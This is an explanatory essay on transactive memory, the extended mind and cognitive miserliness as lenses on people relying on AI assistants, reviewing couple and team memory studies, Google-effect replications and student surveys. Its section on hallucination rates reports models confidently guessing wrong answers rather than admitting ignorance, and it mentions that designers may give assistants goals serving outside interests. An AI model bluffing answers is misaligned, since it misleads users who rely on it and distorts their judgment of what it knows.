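# Transactive memory, the extended mind and cognitive miserliness: three ways to understand dependence on AI for memory and reasoning

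## What are transactive memory, the extended mind and cognitive miserliness?

Transactive memory, the extended mind and cognitive miserliness are three ideas about how people rely on one another, on tools and on mental shortcuts when they remember and think. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, but all three ideas are older than those systems. Transactive memory came from psychological research on couples and groups who remember things for each other, the extended mind from a philosophical argument about notebooks and other aids, and cognitive miserliness from psychological research on how people judge one another. All three apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single program can store and find facts and work through problems.

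Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant three questions in one evening. She asks for a friend's address, which she gave the assistant last spring when the friend moved. She asks what year the Suez crisis began. She also asks whether to accept a job offer in another city, which pays more but would take her away from her parents. The assistant answers all three within a minute.

The address is the clearest case of transactive memory. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in the 1980s that people who live or work together form a shared memory system, which consists of what each person knows and what each knows about the others' knowledge. One partner might remember birthdays and the other tax deadlines, and each knows to ask the other. A person's knowledge of who knows what is called their directory. Ruth has forgotten the street, but her directory still works because she knows the assistant has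 the address. Suez is also in her directory, but less firmly, because she never gave the assistant that fact and only presumes it can supply it. The job offer fits transactive memory poorly because nobody has stored an answer for her to retrieve.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a person's mind can include things outside the head. They relied on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts as cognitive outside it. Their best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory, and they concluded that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. Defenders of the rival embedded view accept that notebooks help people think but deny that a notebook is ever part of anyone's mind. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Ruth may have known the address before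 she asked, although the ordinary view is that she knew only where to find it. The question is stranger for the job offer, where the thing outside her head is a piece of reasoning.

Cognitive miserliness is the tendency to save scarce mental capacity by taking shortcuts, such as stereotypes. The social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor introduced the cognitive miser in a 1984 textbook. In *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor (2020) describe how the idea helped overturn the older view of people as rational actors, and how they later revised it to describe a "motivated tactician", who sometimes takes shortcuts and sometimes thinks more deeply, depending on what the judgment is for. Ruth could perhaps have dated Suez from what she remembers about Eden and Nasser, but she didn't try. It is harder to tell with the job, where she may want a verdict so that she can stop thinking,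 or she may want something to argue with.

The three ideas address different questions: where knowledge sits and how people find it, whose mind it belongs to, and how much effort a person spends. A footnote in Clark and Chalmers quotes a 1995 newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and recognized people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. Wegner's theory fits this arrangement, since John knew that Nell knew the names. The extended mind concerns whether the names were also among his own beliefs, and Clark and Chalmers think a partner can hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Neither idea addresses whether he could have learned the names himself with more effort. Evidence for one idea is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. For example, someone could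 accept every experiment on shared memory and still think the mind is confined to the head.

### Cognitive offloading and metacognition

Ruth uses cognitive offloading for all three questions. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so that the task demands less of the mind. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The term names a behaviour and leaves open how to interpret it.

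Researchers still often use these terms as if they were interchangeable. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, for instance, presents the use of external aids as a case of the extended mind and, in the next sentence, the offloading of memory as the creation of a transactive memory system. This is convenient but imprecise. A baker who sets an alarm for a cake has certainly offloaded something, but we would need one argument to show that the alarm has become part of her mind and another to show that she and the alarm share a memory system.

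According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, offloading memory to external reminders can cut errors in experiments by an order of magnitude or more. But a person who set a reminder for every routine errand would put more time and effort into setting them than they saved her. People therefore have to choose what to offload, and the choice depends on metacognition, a person's judgments about their own knowledge and thinking. Someone who writes down a phone number has judged, perhaps without noticing, that she would otherwise forget it.

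Such judgments are central to Risko and Gilbert's account of offloading, but they can be mistaken. Adults do offload more when a task is harder and when they perform poorly unaided. But the research gathered in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* indicates that they also follow their beliefs about how hard the task is and how good they are at it, even when those beliefs are wrong. A person who underrates her memory hands over work she would have done well, and one who overrates it turns down help she needs. With an AI assistant, Ruth has to judge how good the assistant is at weighing job offers as well as how good she is.

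### The dual-process account

The idea of a cognitive miser assumes that there is an easy way and an effortful way to reach an answer. In the popular version of the dual-process account, these are fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) gives a more careful version, which matters because the popular one allows several bad inferences.

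On their definition, the intuitive kind of process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes minimal demands on working memory, the limited capacity with which people hold and manipulate information. The reflective kind needs working memory and lets people think hypothetically, which requires keeping a supposition separate from what they actually believe. The other features usually listed (fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) typically accompany one kind or the other but are not part of the definition. The speed of an answer doesn't determine whether it is right, and a rule that someone has practised for long enough becomes intuitive.

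Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 as generic terms in 1999. Both psychologists have since replaced them with "Type 1" and "Type 2", arguing that the older labels suggest the brain has exactly two systems, when System 1 covers many, including those for emotional responses, implicit learning and overlearned habits. The older labels remain in use, and they do little harm if readers take them as names for two kinds of processing.

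Evans and Stanovich hold that System 1 supplies a default answer, and System 2 may or may not intervene. A card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates this. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 3 could. Around 10 percent of people choose correctly. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the two symbols named in the rule.

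When experimenters hurry people or load their working memory with a second task, people become more likely to choose the symbols named in the rule. Evans and Stanovich take this to mean that the matching answer was the default all along and that the check on it has failed. If pressure only made the puzzle harder, one would expect people to guess and their wrong answers to vary. Evans and Stanovich also report that people who give the matching answer justify it by the logic of the task, and they know of no case in which someone attributed a wrong answer to an established bias of this sort. A plausible justification is therefore rather weak evidence that a person reasoned their way to the answer.

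Critics doubt that there are two kinds of process. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul object that the supposed features of each system do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so one kind of process is enough to explain both. Evans and Stanovich concede that definitions have been loose and that the features do not always occur together, but they think this refutes only a version of the theory in which every feature is essential. To support their own version, they cite brain imaging, in which different regions are active when people answer from belief and from logic, and the finding that intelligence correlates much more with reflective answers than with intuitive ones. Their reply seems fair, but on this narrower theory nobody can infer from the speed of Ruth's decision that she failed to think about it.

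Being able to reason carefully is also different from being willing to do it. In one experiment that Evans and Stanovich cite, people of higher ability suppressed the influence of their beliefs on a logic problem only when the instructions told them to reason logically. They were capable of System 2 thinking but did not use it unprompted. The miser hypothesis is about this willingness, which psychologists also hope to measure with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers.

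### How an AI assistant differs from a notebook or a search engine

Ruth could have kept the address in a notebook and looked up Suez with a search engine, but neither would have advised her about the job.

A notebook stores what its owner wrote in it. A traditional search engine finds pages that other people wrote, but the searcher still has to choose among them, read them and put together an answer. An AI assistant composes the answer. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes these tools by the type of work people offload: memory to search engines, computation to calculators, and also reasoning, synthesis and evaluation to generative AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative systems take over the composing.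 They offer this as a reason why AI might erode skills where calculators did not, but acknowledge that this is a hypothesis with early and limited support. The boundary between search engines and AI assistants has also blurred, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results and assistants search the web.

An assistant can also reason about Ruth's decision. It can compare her new salary with rents in the other city, ask how often she sees her parents, and recommend that she decline. She would otherwise have had to do this work herself or leave it undone, but she hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts a student who asks for a counterexample, or for the weak points in a solution, with one who asks for the solution before making sense of the problem. Both have offloaded reasoning to the same tool, but the first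 has kept the standards needed to judge the result.

An assistant may also keep a record of its user. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, point out that people can tell an assistant what to remember, and that it can tailor its replies to their history and offer reminders unprompted. They see this as a two-way exchange that the web mostly lacked. A notebook also holds information about its owner, but only what she decided to write. An assistant with a memory feature may retain things that Ruth mentioned in passing and never meant to store, and those may shape its advice about the job.

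Unease about such tools is very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (English translation on Perseus), King Thamus complains that writing will make learners forgetful, since it is "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", and will give them only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates adds that written words just repeat themselves when questioned, the only part of the complaint that doesn't apply to an AI assistant.

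### Three senses of dependence

People who worry that someone "depends on AI" may mean that she uses it often, does worse without it, or cannot judge what it produces. Each of these can occur without the others, but people easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Frequent use is the easiest to measure. Margondai and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 31 percent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day and, by late 2025, 21 percent of workers reported that AI did at least some of their work. Frequent use alone is not much of a worry, since people also consult clocks all day.

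Unaided performance is what a person can do without the tool. Clark and Chalmers treat a drop in performance as normal, because removing the external part of a working system lowers competence just as removing part of the brain would. A driver who gets lost without satellite navigation may never have been able to find the way. To show that the tool made her worse at finding her way, researchers would have to compare her unaided performance now with her unaided performance before she used it, or with that of similar drivers who never did.

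The inability to judge an answer has more to do with understanding. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* describes students who let an assistant formulate the problem, organize the evidence and explain the choices, and who may then lack the mental structure to recall, explain or defend the answer. This can happen on first use. A tenant who asks an assistant once about an unfamiliar point of law may be unable to tell good advice from bad. An accountant who works in a spreadsheet all day spots an absurd total at once, even though she would be painfully slow without the spreadsheet. Ruth is in both positions in one evening. She can check the date of the Suez crisis in an encyclopedia, but no encyclopedia covers her job offer. She has to assess the reasoning itself, which requires some of the understanding she would have gained by doing it.

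Patients and legal clients have also long followed advice they cannot assess, relying on evidence about the adviser, such as a licence, a reputation or a record in one field. An AI assistant answers questions in every field in much the same confident prose, so a correct answer about Suez is weak evidence that it is right about the job.

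## How do people share memory, and can an AI system take part?

Wegner developed the theory of transactive memory over about ten years, first setting it out in 1985 with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel in a chapter about couples. They described such a system as "a combination of individual minds and the communication among them". In *Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1987) presented the theory as a new analysis of the "group mind", an older idea that groups have mental lives of their own. On his account, a couple can remember things that neither partner could alone, using only their two ordinary memories and the talk between them.

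Psychologists divide an individual's memory into encoding (taking information in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back). Wegner argued that a couple can do each of these jointly. When they encode something, they may discuss which of them will remember it and under what heading. One partner may then store the details while the other stores only a label, such as "Helen deals with that". To retrieve the details, the second partner asks the first. This saves effort, but details can change when one partner tells them to the other, and each may wrongly assume that the other is keeping track.

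Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, compared people who remember together to computers in a network. People can't read from and write to the same store, as some computers do, so they are more like separate machines that each keep a short record of what the others hold. Wegner named three processes that keep such a network working. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means passing new information to the person who should keep it. Retrieval coordination means planning a search based on who knows what.

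Ruth's parents, Helen and David, share memory in this way. Helen was at home when an engineer installed their new boiler, and she talked to him for an hour. David has since thought of her as the one who knows about the boiler, so he has updated his directory without either of them agreeing to it. In October the manufacturer rings while Helen is out to say that the warranty will lapse unless someone services the boiler by the end of November. David tells Helen the terms that evening and then forgets them, so the information has gone to the person who looks after that subject. In January the heating fails, and David asks Helen whether the warranty still covers them. She can't remember, but she knows that she put the papers with the ones for the car, and David, who looks after the car, knows which drawer those are in.

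This could easily have gone wrong in October. If David had mentioned the call only in passing, Helen might have thought he was dealing with it because he had taken the call, while he thought she was because it concerned the boiler. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes both kinds of clue. People start with stereotypes about age and sex, which give them a rough idea of what even a stranger knows. They then agree that one of them will take charge of something, such as the bills, or infer expertise from tastes (a partner who likes the zoo may know about animals). They also notice who heard about something first, most recently or at greatest length. Sometimes they defer to a partner only because they know so little themselves that almost anyone seems like an expert.

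### What couples and strangers remembered

Wegner and his co-authors tested the theory on 59 couples at Trinity University in Texas who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. Some people did a memory task with their partner, and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair spent about eight minutes reading 64 sentences on cards, without discussing them, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The items came from seven categories, including food, history, television and alcohol ("Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur").

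The experimenters let some pairs manage as they liked and gave the others a plan that made one person responsible for certain categories and the other responsible for the rest. They copied each plan from an earlier participant's answers about who was the expert in what, so it did not necessarily match the pair's own habits. Every pair expected a joint test, but after five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down alone whatever they could remember. The pair got credit for any item that either of them recalled.

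| Average items recalled by the pair | No plan | Imposed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Couples remembered nearly four more items than pairs of strangers when they had no plan, but over six fewer when they were given one. Wegner and colleagues concluded that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour and that the plan interfered with it. The questionnaires give this some support. On average, partners agreed about which of them knew more in 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for pairs of strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. The plan had no effect on how many jigsaw pieces a couple put together, so it didn't simply make them perform worse in general.

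The evidence that the plan did harm is stronger than the evidence for the couples' advantage without one. That advantage is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The figures for strangers are also inconsistent, appearing as 27.64 and 30.14 in one passage and as 25.43 and 30.78 in another. The reported test of the difference between strangers with and without a plan fits the first pair, so the second is probably a mistake. In the first pair, strangers recalled 2.5 more items with a plan than without one, but the gain was not significant.

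It is less clear that the couples divided the work. If they had, the items partners remembered should have overlapped less than those strangers remembered. But the balance between items that both members recalled (5.28 on average) and items that only one recalled (22.88) did not depend on whether the pair was a couple. Individuals remembered more items when they sat with their own partner (18.90) than with a stranger (16.31).

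Compared with strangers, people in couples did significantly worse on only one kind of item, those in which they considered themselves the expert and which the plan also assigned to them. They recalled 17 percent of these, while strangers recalled 28 percent. This makes interference between two plans a more puzzling explanation, because interference should do the most damage where the plans disagree, and here they agreed. Wegner and colleagues suggest that people falter when told to do what they already do, as a tennis player's stroke falters under analysis. They call this explanation preliminary, and it relies on only 21 pairs. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that partners approach a joint memory task differently from strangers, but poor evidence about how.

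A 2018 review, *Transactive memory in small intimate groups*, identifies two general difficulties with Wegner's theory that apply here. Researchers must decide whether they are studying the individual or the group, and they must show that the group's memory is more than the sum of its members' memories.

### From couples to teams

Researchers soon extended the theory from intimate couples to laboratory groups, product development teams, global sales teams and air traffic control (Lewis and Herndon, 2011). In a well-known series of experiments, Diane Liang and colleagues trained people to assemble radios. Groups that trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members trained separately. A team-building exercise did not produce the same benefit, so liking one's teammates was probably not the cause.

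The management researcher Kyle Lewis published the standard questionnaire on transactive memory in 2003. It asks team members whether they know different things (specialization), how confident they are that what the others know is accurate (credibility), and how smoothly they combine their knowledge without much prompting or duplicated effort (coordination). A couple like Helen and David would presumably score well on all three.

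High scores suggest a shared memory system, but a team can score high without having much of one. For instance, its members may trust one another but be wrong about who knows what. Some researchers therefore test directories more directly, by asking members who knows what and checking whether their answers agree and are correct. Established work groups that scored higher on a combined measure, which included agreement and accuracy, tended to perform better. Most recent research on AI, however, uses questions modelled on Lewis's.

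### Does each side have a directory?

In interviews averaging 29 minutes, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, asked 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work, eleven of them daily or nearly so, how working with it compared with working with colleagues. The study had no separate group who worked only with people, so the comparison depends on how the same 14 people remembered both experiences.

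The interviewees did have a directory entry for AI. They considered it good at editing text and code, and most trusted it when they had already decided on the content. They were much warier of the facts it gave them, and one complained that it "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". So their entries described tasks more than subjects. Helen knows that David is good on cars and hopeless on medicine, but few users could say whether an assistant is better on the Suez crisis or on boiler warranties.

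The clues people use to judge each other's knowledge don't help much with an AI system. A user cannot see which texts a model was trained on, or how often a subject came up in them. A person who knows little about a subject will also tend to defer to the assistant because, as Wegner and colleagues argued, almost anyone would seem more expert. The provider may then replace the model but keep its name, so the user's experience is with a model they are no longer using. And people sometimes mistake what a machine supplied for what they knew themselves, which would make them misjudge their own knowledge too.

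On the assistant's side, the interviewees found almost no directory of what users knew. One said that a colleague would give him less context on a subject he already knew well, but an assistant would not. The assistant's answers suited people better after they had explained a good deal in a conversation, but this did not last. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," said one.

That complaint is probably more out of date than the rest of the study. Assistants with a memory feature can now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, as Wilson and colleagues describe. A 2000 experiment by Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky suggests that this could be enough for a useful directory. Before a group began its task, they gave its members rankings of one another's skills without letting them talk, which improved both the group's transactive memory scores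 and its performance. By analogy, an assistant with an accurate profile of Ruth could have a useful directory of her skills without having lived with her. But she would have to keep the profile accurate, because an assistant normally has no record that she has taken a course in employment law unless she mentions the course or gives the assistant access to something that does.

Allocation is also lopsided. The interviewees described uploading documents, pasting in notes and copying the results into their reports. They decided what the assistant received, and it rarely sent them information because that information belonged to their field. A colleague who hears about a new regulation might forward it to the person who handles compliance. Meske and colleagues report that their interviewees saw this initiative as a main difference between people and AI, and one described the relationship as that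 of boss and employee. Some assistants now offer unprompted reminders, but these usually repeat what the user put in. The user can at least stop memorizing what the assistant holds, and research on the Google effect suggests that people who expect to find a fact again tend to remember where it is rather than the fact itself.

### Does the assistant keep its share?

After David tells Helen about the warranty, he can safely forget it only if she remembers it. For an AI assistant, we have to distinguish general knowledge from what a particular user has told it. The date of the Suez crisis is available in every new conversation, but the address of Ruth's friend is available only if the memory feature saved it, the provider kept it, and the software finds it again when she asks.

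Saving information does not guarantee that it will be useful later. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) worked separately with Claude and ChatGPT to analyse the same 843-turn, five-session record of a person building a mobile app with an AI assistant. Both analyses began with what the assistant could recall and moved to whether the recalled material was usable. The analysis with Claude became a study of "continuity labour", the work of keeping a long collaboration usable. This was one researcher's reading of one project, so it cannot establish how common the problem is. But it points to work that Helen and David hardly notice, because each of them keeps their own part of the household's knowledge up to date.

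Losing a memory partner, whether human or AI, leaves a person worse off. Wegner and colleagues observe that after a break-up, a person suddenly becomes responsible for everything their partner used to handle, and is likely to deal badly with new information in those areas for a while. Someone who loses access to an AI assistant's saved history likewise loses what it contained, but can usually get general knowledge, such as the date of the Suez crisis, from another assistant.

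### Answering without knowing the answer

A shared memory also depends on people admitting what they don't know. If David asks Helen about the warranty and she says she doesn't know, he looks elsewhere. If she invents an answer, he stops looking and is left with a wrong answer, and he may also remember her as a reliable source on warranties.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, as a percentage of the questions it did not answer correctly. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", which the firm published in late October, reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5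 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which is different from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20. It gives 90 answers, and 89 percent of them are right. A second model answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the other 60. It gives 46 answers, and 87 percent of them are right. The second model's hallucination rate is a fifth of the first's, yet a user should trust an answer from either about equally. The lower rate means that when the second model lacks the answer, it nearly always declines to give one, so the user can ask someone else, whereas the first gives a wrong answer half the time.

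For transactive memory, differences in how often models say "I don't know" may matter more than any one model's rate. A person who gets used to an assistant that says it often, and then switches to one that seldom does, will carry over a directory entry that no longer holds. People bluff too, but a spouse's bluffing is fairly stable, and most people can recognize it after a few years.

### Is the assistant a partner?

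Some researchers conclude that an AI system can be a full part of a transactive memory system. Hopf and colleagues argued in 2024 that people take an intelligent agent into their shared memory once it has shown that it can do a task well enough, and more readily as the task becomes more complex and requires more knowledge. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) builds on this view. The view fits how people use an assistant. They learn what it is good for, hand over part of the work and come back for the results.

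Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, give AI systems a place in a group's memory, attention and reasoning without calling them the cultural peers of its human members. They argue that members of such a group need some representation of one another's goals and knowledge, and ways of interacting that align them. They also raise a difficulty that Wegner did not face with couples, which is that an AI system's designers may give it goals, such as making a profit, that serve people outside the group. Helen, by contrast, has no commercial interest in whether David finds the boiler papers.

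Meske and colleagues think the relationship is too one-sided for the theory to apply unchanged. The user has a directory but the assistant lacks a lasting one, and the assistant responds to the user's direction. They propose adding to the theory a kind of memory that lasts for one conversation, and "trust markers" in the user's directory that prompt checking. They read the original theory as predicting that people drop an unreliable source, but their interviewees kept using AI and verified its output.

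The proposal for trust markers seems unnecessary. Most people have a friend who knows a lot about a subject but makes some of it up, and they still ask that friend questions without believing every answer. Wegner's directory can surely include which sources need checking. The objection about temporary memory is also weaker where an assistant keeps information between conversations.

The missing directory is a more serious problem, because Wegner defined the system by what each party knows about the other as well as by what each knows. If only the user has a directory, the assistant resembles a very good reference book. The theory treats books and notes as external storage, for which a person remembers a label and a location. Being good at a task isn't enough to make the assistant a partner, since a pocket calculator is good at arithmetic. An assistant with an accurate, lasting profile of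 its user comes closer to being one, and an assistant that also passes on new information unasked comes closer still. Whether an AI system can take part therefore depends partly on the product and on how someone has set it up.

### Does a good partnership go with critical thinking?

Akgun and Toker treat the partnership as something real that can be measured. Their TMS-GenAI questionnaire adapts Lewis's dimensions to AI and adds questions about a person's own ability to think and remember, and their familiarity with the tool. They gave it to 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They also asked whether the students had thought critically while using AI for an academic task, for example by assessing the quality of its output. To stay in the sample, students who answered yes had to name at least one method they had used or describe one of their own.

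Familiarity with AI predicted critical thinking only indirectly. Students who were more familiar with AI divided and coordinated work with it more and reworked its output more, and students who did either were more likely to report critical thinking. Akgun and Toker conclude that how people organize their work with AI matters more than how much they know about it or how confident they feel.

The data give this only modest support. The strongest correlation with critical thinking was .173, for specialization and coordination, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variation. Critical thinking was measured by each student's yes-or-no answer to one question. Students were surveyed only once, so those who already think critically may be the ones who divide up their work. The significance results also look inconsistent. The analysis dropped a factor called collaboration because its correlation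 of .094 was not significant, but kept a confidence measure whose correlation of .080 was reported as significant. With the same number of students, the smaller correlation cannot be significant if the larger one is not.

Students who said that the AI's draft had shaped and limited their work also tended to say that they had transformed it with their own ideas (the two scores correlated at .623). This suggests that the questions partly measured something else. Akgun and Toker take the correlation to mean that some students engage more intensely with a draft in every way, but it could also mean that some students tend to agree with survey questions.

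Credibility had essentially no relationship with critical thinking (.027), which fits poorly with a theory that treats trust in a partner's knowledge as a sign of a good system. Perhaps trust has opposite effects here, making students more willing to work with the assistant but less inclined to check it. Higher credibility is a good sign on Lewis's questionnaire when the team is human, but a lower score may be better for teachers who want students to verify what AI produces.

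Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, set out to lower it. They studied an undergraduate course in visual analytics in which students used Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small language model with 7 billion parameters that could run on their own computers. The model was useful for ideas and explanations but made enough visible mistakes to give students regular practice in catching them. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One had to attempt each task before consulting the model, another could consult it at any time but had to check its output against course materials, and a control group used it however they liked. Forty-two students completed surveys at the start, middle and end.

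By the middle of the course, both groups with instructions rated the model as less credible than they had at the start, while the control group, which could use it without restrictions, rated it as more credible. At the end, average credibility ratings, adjusted for starting scores, were 5.65 for students who had to think first, 6.22 for those who had to verify and 6.60 for the control group. Only the difference between the think-first group and the control group was statistically significant. Ratings of specialization and coordination did not differ significantly.

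Islam and colleagues give part of the credit to the weaker model, but their experiment can't show that it helped. Every student used it, including the control group, whose trust rose by mid-course despite the model's mistakes. To test its effect, they would have needed a group that did the same tasks with a stronger model. The instructions seem to have made a difference, but with 12 to 18 students in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The surveys recorded what students thought of the model, not how often they checked it or whether they caught its errors, so a student who distrusted correct and incorrect answers alike would have looked like a success.

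The students' comments show how directories change. Several said they had accepted fluent answers until they caught mistakes, and then became more careful. One reasoned from the small model's errors that "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate". That caution may be useful, but the student was guessing about a model they were not using, and larger models usually know more. A directory entry for AI in general is crude when systems differ as widely as the Artificial Analysis figures suggest.

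### Do people still ask their colleagues?

A team's shared memory could suffer even if every member used AI well. When a developer asks a colleague about a database, she gets an answer and confirms that he is the person to ask. He learns what she is working on and where she is stuck. If she asks an assistant instead, she may get the answer sooner, but she and her colleague learn nothing about each other. Over time the team might lose track of who knows what and not notice until the assistant could not help.

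Meske and colleagues found that their interviewees often turned to AI before asking other people. Earlier research on software developers reports a similar shift, which led to fewer interruptions but also fewer opportunities for mentoring.

Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, found the opposite association in a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI tools in teams. Those who used AI more when they needed expertise also consulted their peers more. More consultation was associated with fewer "community smells", software researchers' term for problems such as knowledge that stays with a few developers. For communication and coordinating work, AI use was associated with better reported quality but not with how often developers interacted. Annunziata and colleagues conclude that AI complements colleagues in both kinds of work instead of replacing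 them.

The survey is evidence against the prediction that a developer who asks AI more will ask people less. But it doesn't show that using AI leads anyone to consult a colleague. Developers who like asking for help may ask everyone, including the software, and teams that talk a lot may also be quick to adopt new tools. All 152 developers in the survey used AI, so they can't be compared with developers who didn't. AI may also take over the easy questions and leave people with harder ones to discuss. The number of conversations could then rise even as junior developers lost the simple exchanges through which they used to learn who knew what.

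Annunziata and colleagues left credibility out of their study. They define it as a judgment about human teammates and treat trust in AI separately, whereas Akgun and Toker count both as credibility. Separating them is better, because a high score means something very different in each case. But because Annunziata and colleagues did not measure credibility, their survey cannot show whether developers who trust AI more come to trust their colleagues less.

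Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the team. Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic system. Teams that used it as a source of knowledge produced more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them, and that larger groups could do worse as a result. This is the most troubling finding for transactive memory, which is useful only because people know different things. If five colleagues get their answers from the same assistant, each may be right more often, but they have less reason to ask one another.

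## Do people remember less when they can look things up or ask an AI?

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner proposed that people use the internet as a memory partner, much as David uses Helen. In *Google Effects on Memory*, published in *Science*, they predicted that people would remember less of what they expected to find again, and would instead remember where to find it. Psychologists now call this the Google effect. The paper reported four experiments, each with about 30 to 70 students. The experiments measured different things, and later researchers have confirmed only some of the results.

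### What Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found

One of the experiments tested what comes to mind when people face hard questions, rather than their memory for facts. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then did a Stroop task, in which they pressed a key to show whether each word they saw was red or blue. People are slower to identify the colour of a word that is already on their mind, because its meaning distracts them. After hard questions, the students were especially slow with words such as "Google" and "Yahoo". Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer automatically think of the internet.

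In the experiment closest to the popular idea of the Google effect, students read 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. The experimenters also asked some students in each half to try to remember the statements. Afterwards, everyone wrote down as many as they could. Students who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled roughly 30 percent of them, while those who expected it to save them recalled roughly 20 percent. Asking students to remember the statements made no significant difference.

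In another experiment, students were told after each statement that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder, or erased it, with a third of the statements in each group. The students then saw the statements again, some with a detail changed, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They did well overall, but best on the statements they thought had been erased. They were also better at remembering that the computer had saved a statement than that it had erased one. Sparrow and colleagues took this to mean that people keep track of what they can find again. But two-thirds of the statements were in the saved groups, so students who guessed "saved" whenever they were unsure would have produced the same pattern.

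In the last experiment, the computer put each statement in one of six folders with bland names such as "FACTS" and "INFO". Students wrote down all the statements they could remember, and the experimenters then asked them which folder held the statement about the ostrich, and so on. The students named the right folder for about half of the statements but had recalled only about a quarter of them. This is the main evidence that people remember where to find information better than they remember the information itself, but the comparison is unfair. The folder question reminded students of the statement and gave them six possible answers, so they could guess correctly about one time in six. When they wrote down the statements, they had no reminder and almost no chance of guessing correctly.

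Nobody in the three memory experiments looked anything up online. A writer in The Psychologist pointed out that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the trivia in notebooks or told it to friends. Wegner's theory began with couples, so he would presumably have agreed. The results don't show that the internet affects memory differently from any other dependable store of information.

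### Which results have held up?

The colour-naming result has not been replicated. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including this one. Their repeat of the colour-naming experiment, with 234 participants, found no significant effect. Sparrow objected, among other things, that they had shown each word several times and had used words from 2006, such as "modem", that no longer brought the internet to mind.

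Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the test with these objections in mind. German participants saw each word only once, and the internet words were current ones such as "WLAN" and "smartphone". After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis responded to internet words in an average of 821 milliseconds and to other words in 825. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Yet 73 percent of those who answered a question about their habits said they would normally look up a hard question online. People can evidently rely on the internet even when hard questions don't make them think of it in a way that slows their responses.

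Hesselmann also found problems in the original report. Sparrow and colleagues reported 46 participants, but some of their statistics implied 69. Their main analysis compared only four words (Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike), although students had seen many more. They did not explain why they chose those four. If they chose them after seeing the results, they could easily have mistaken chance for an effect.

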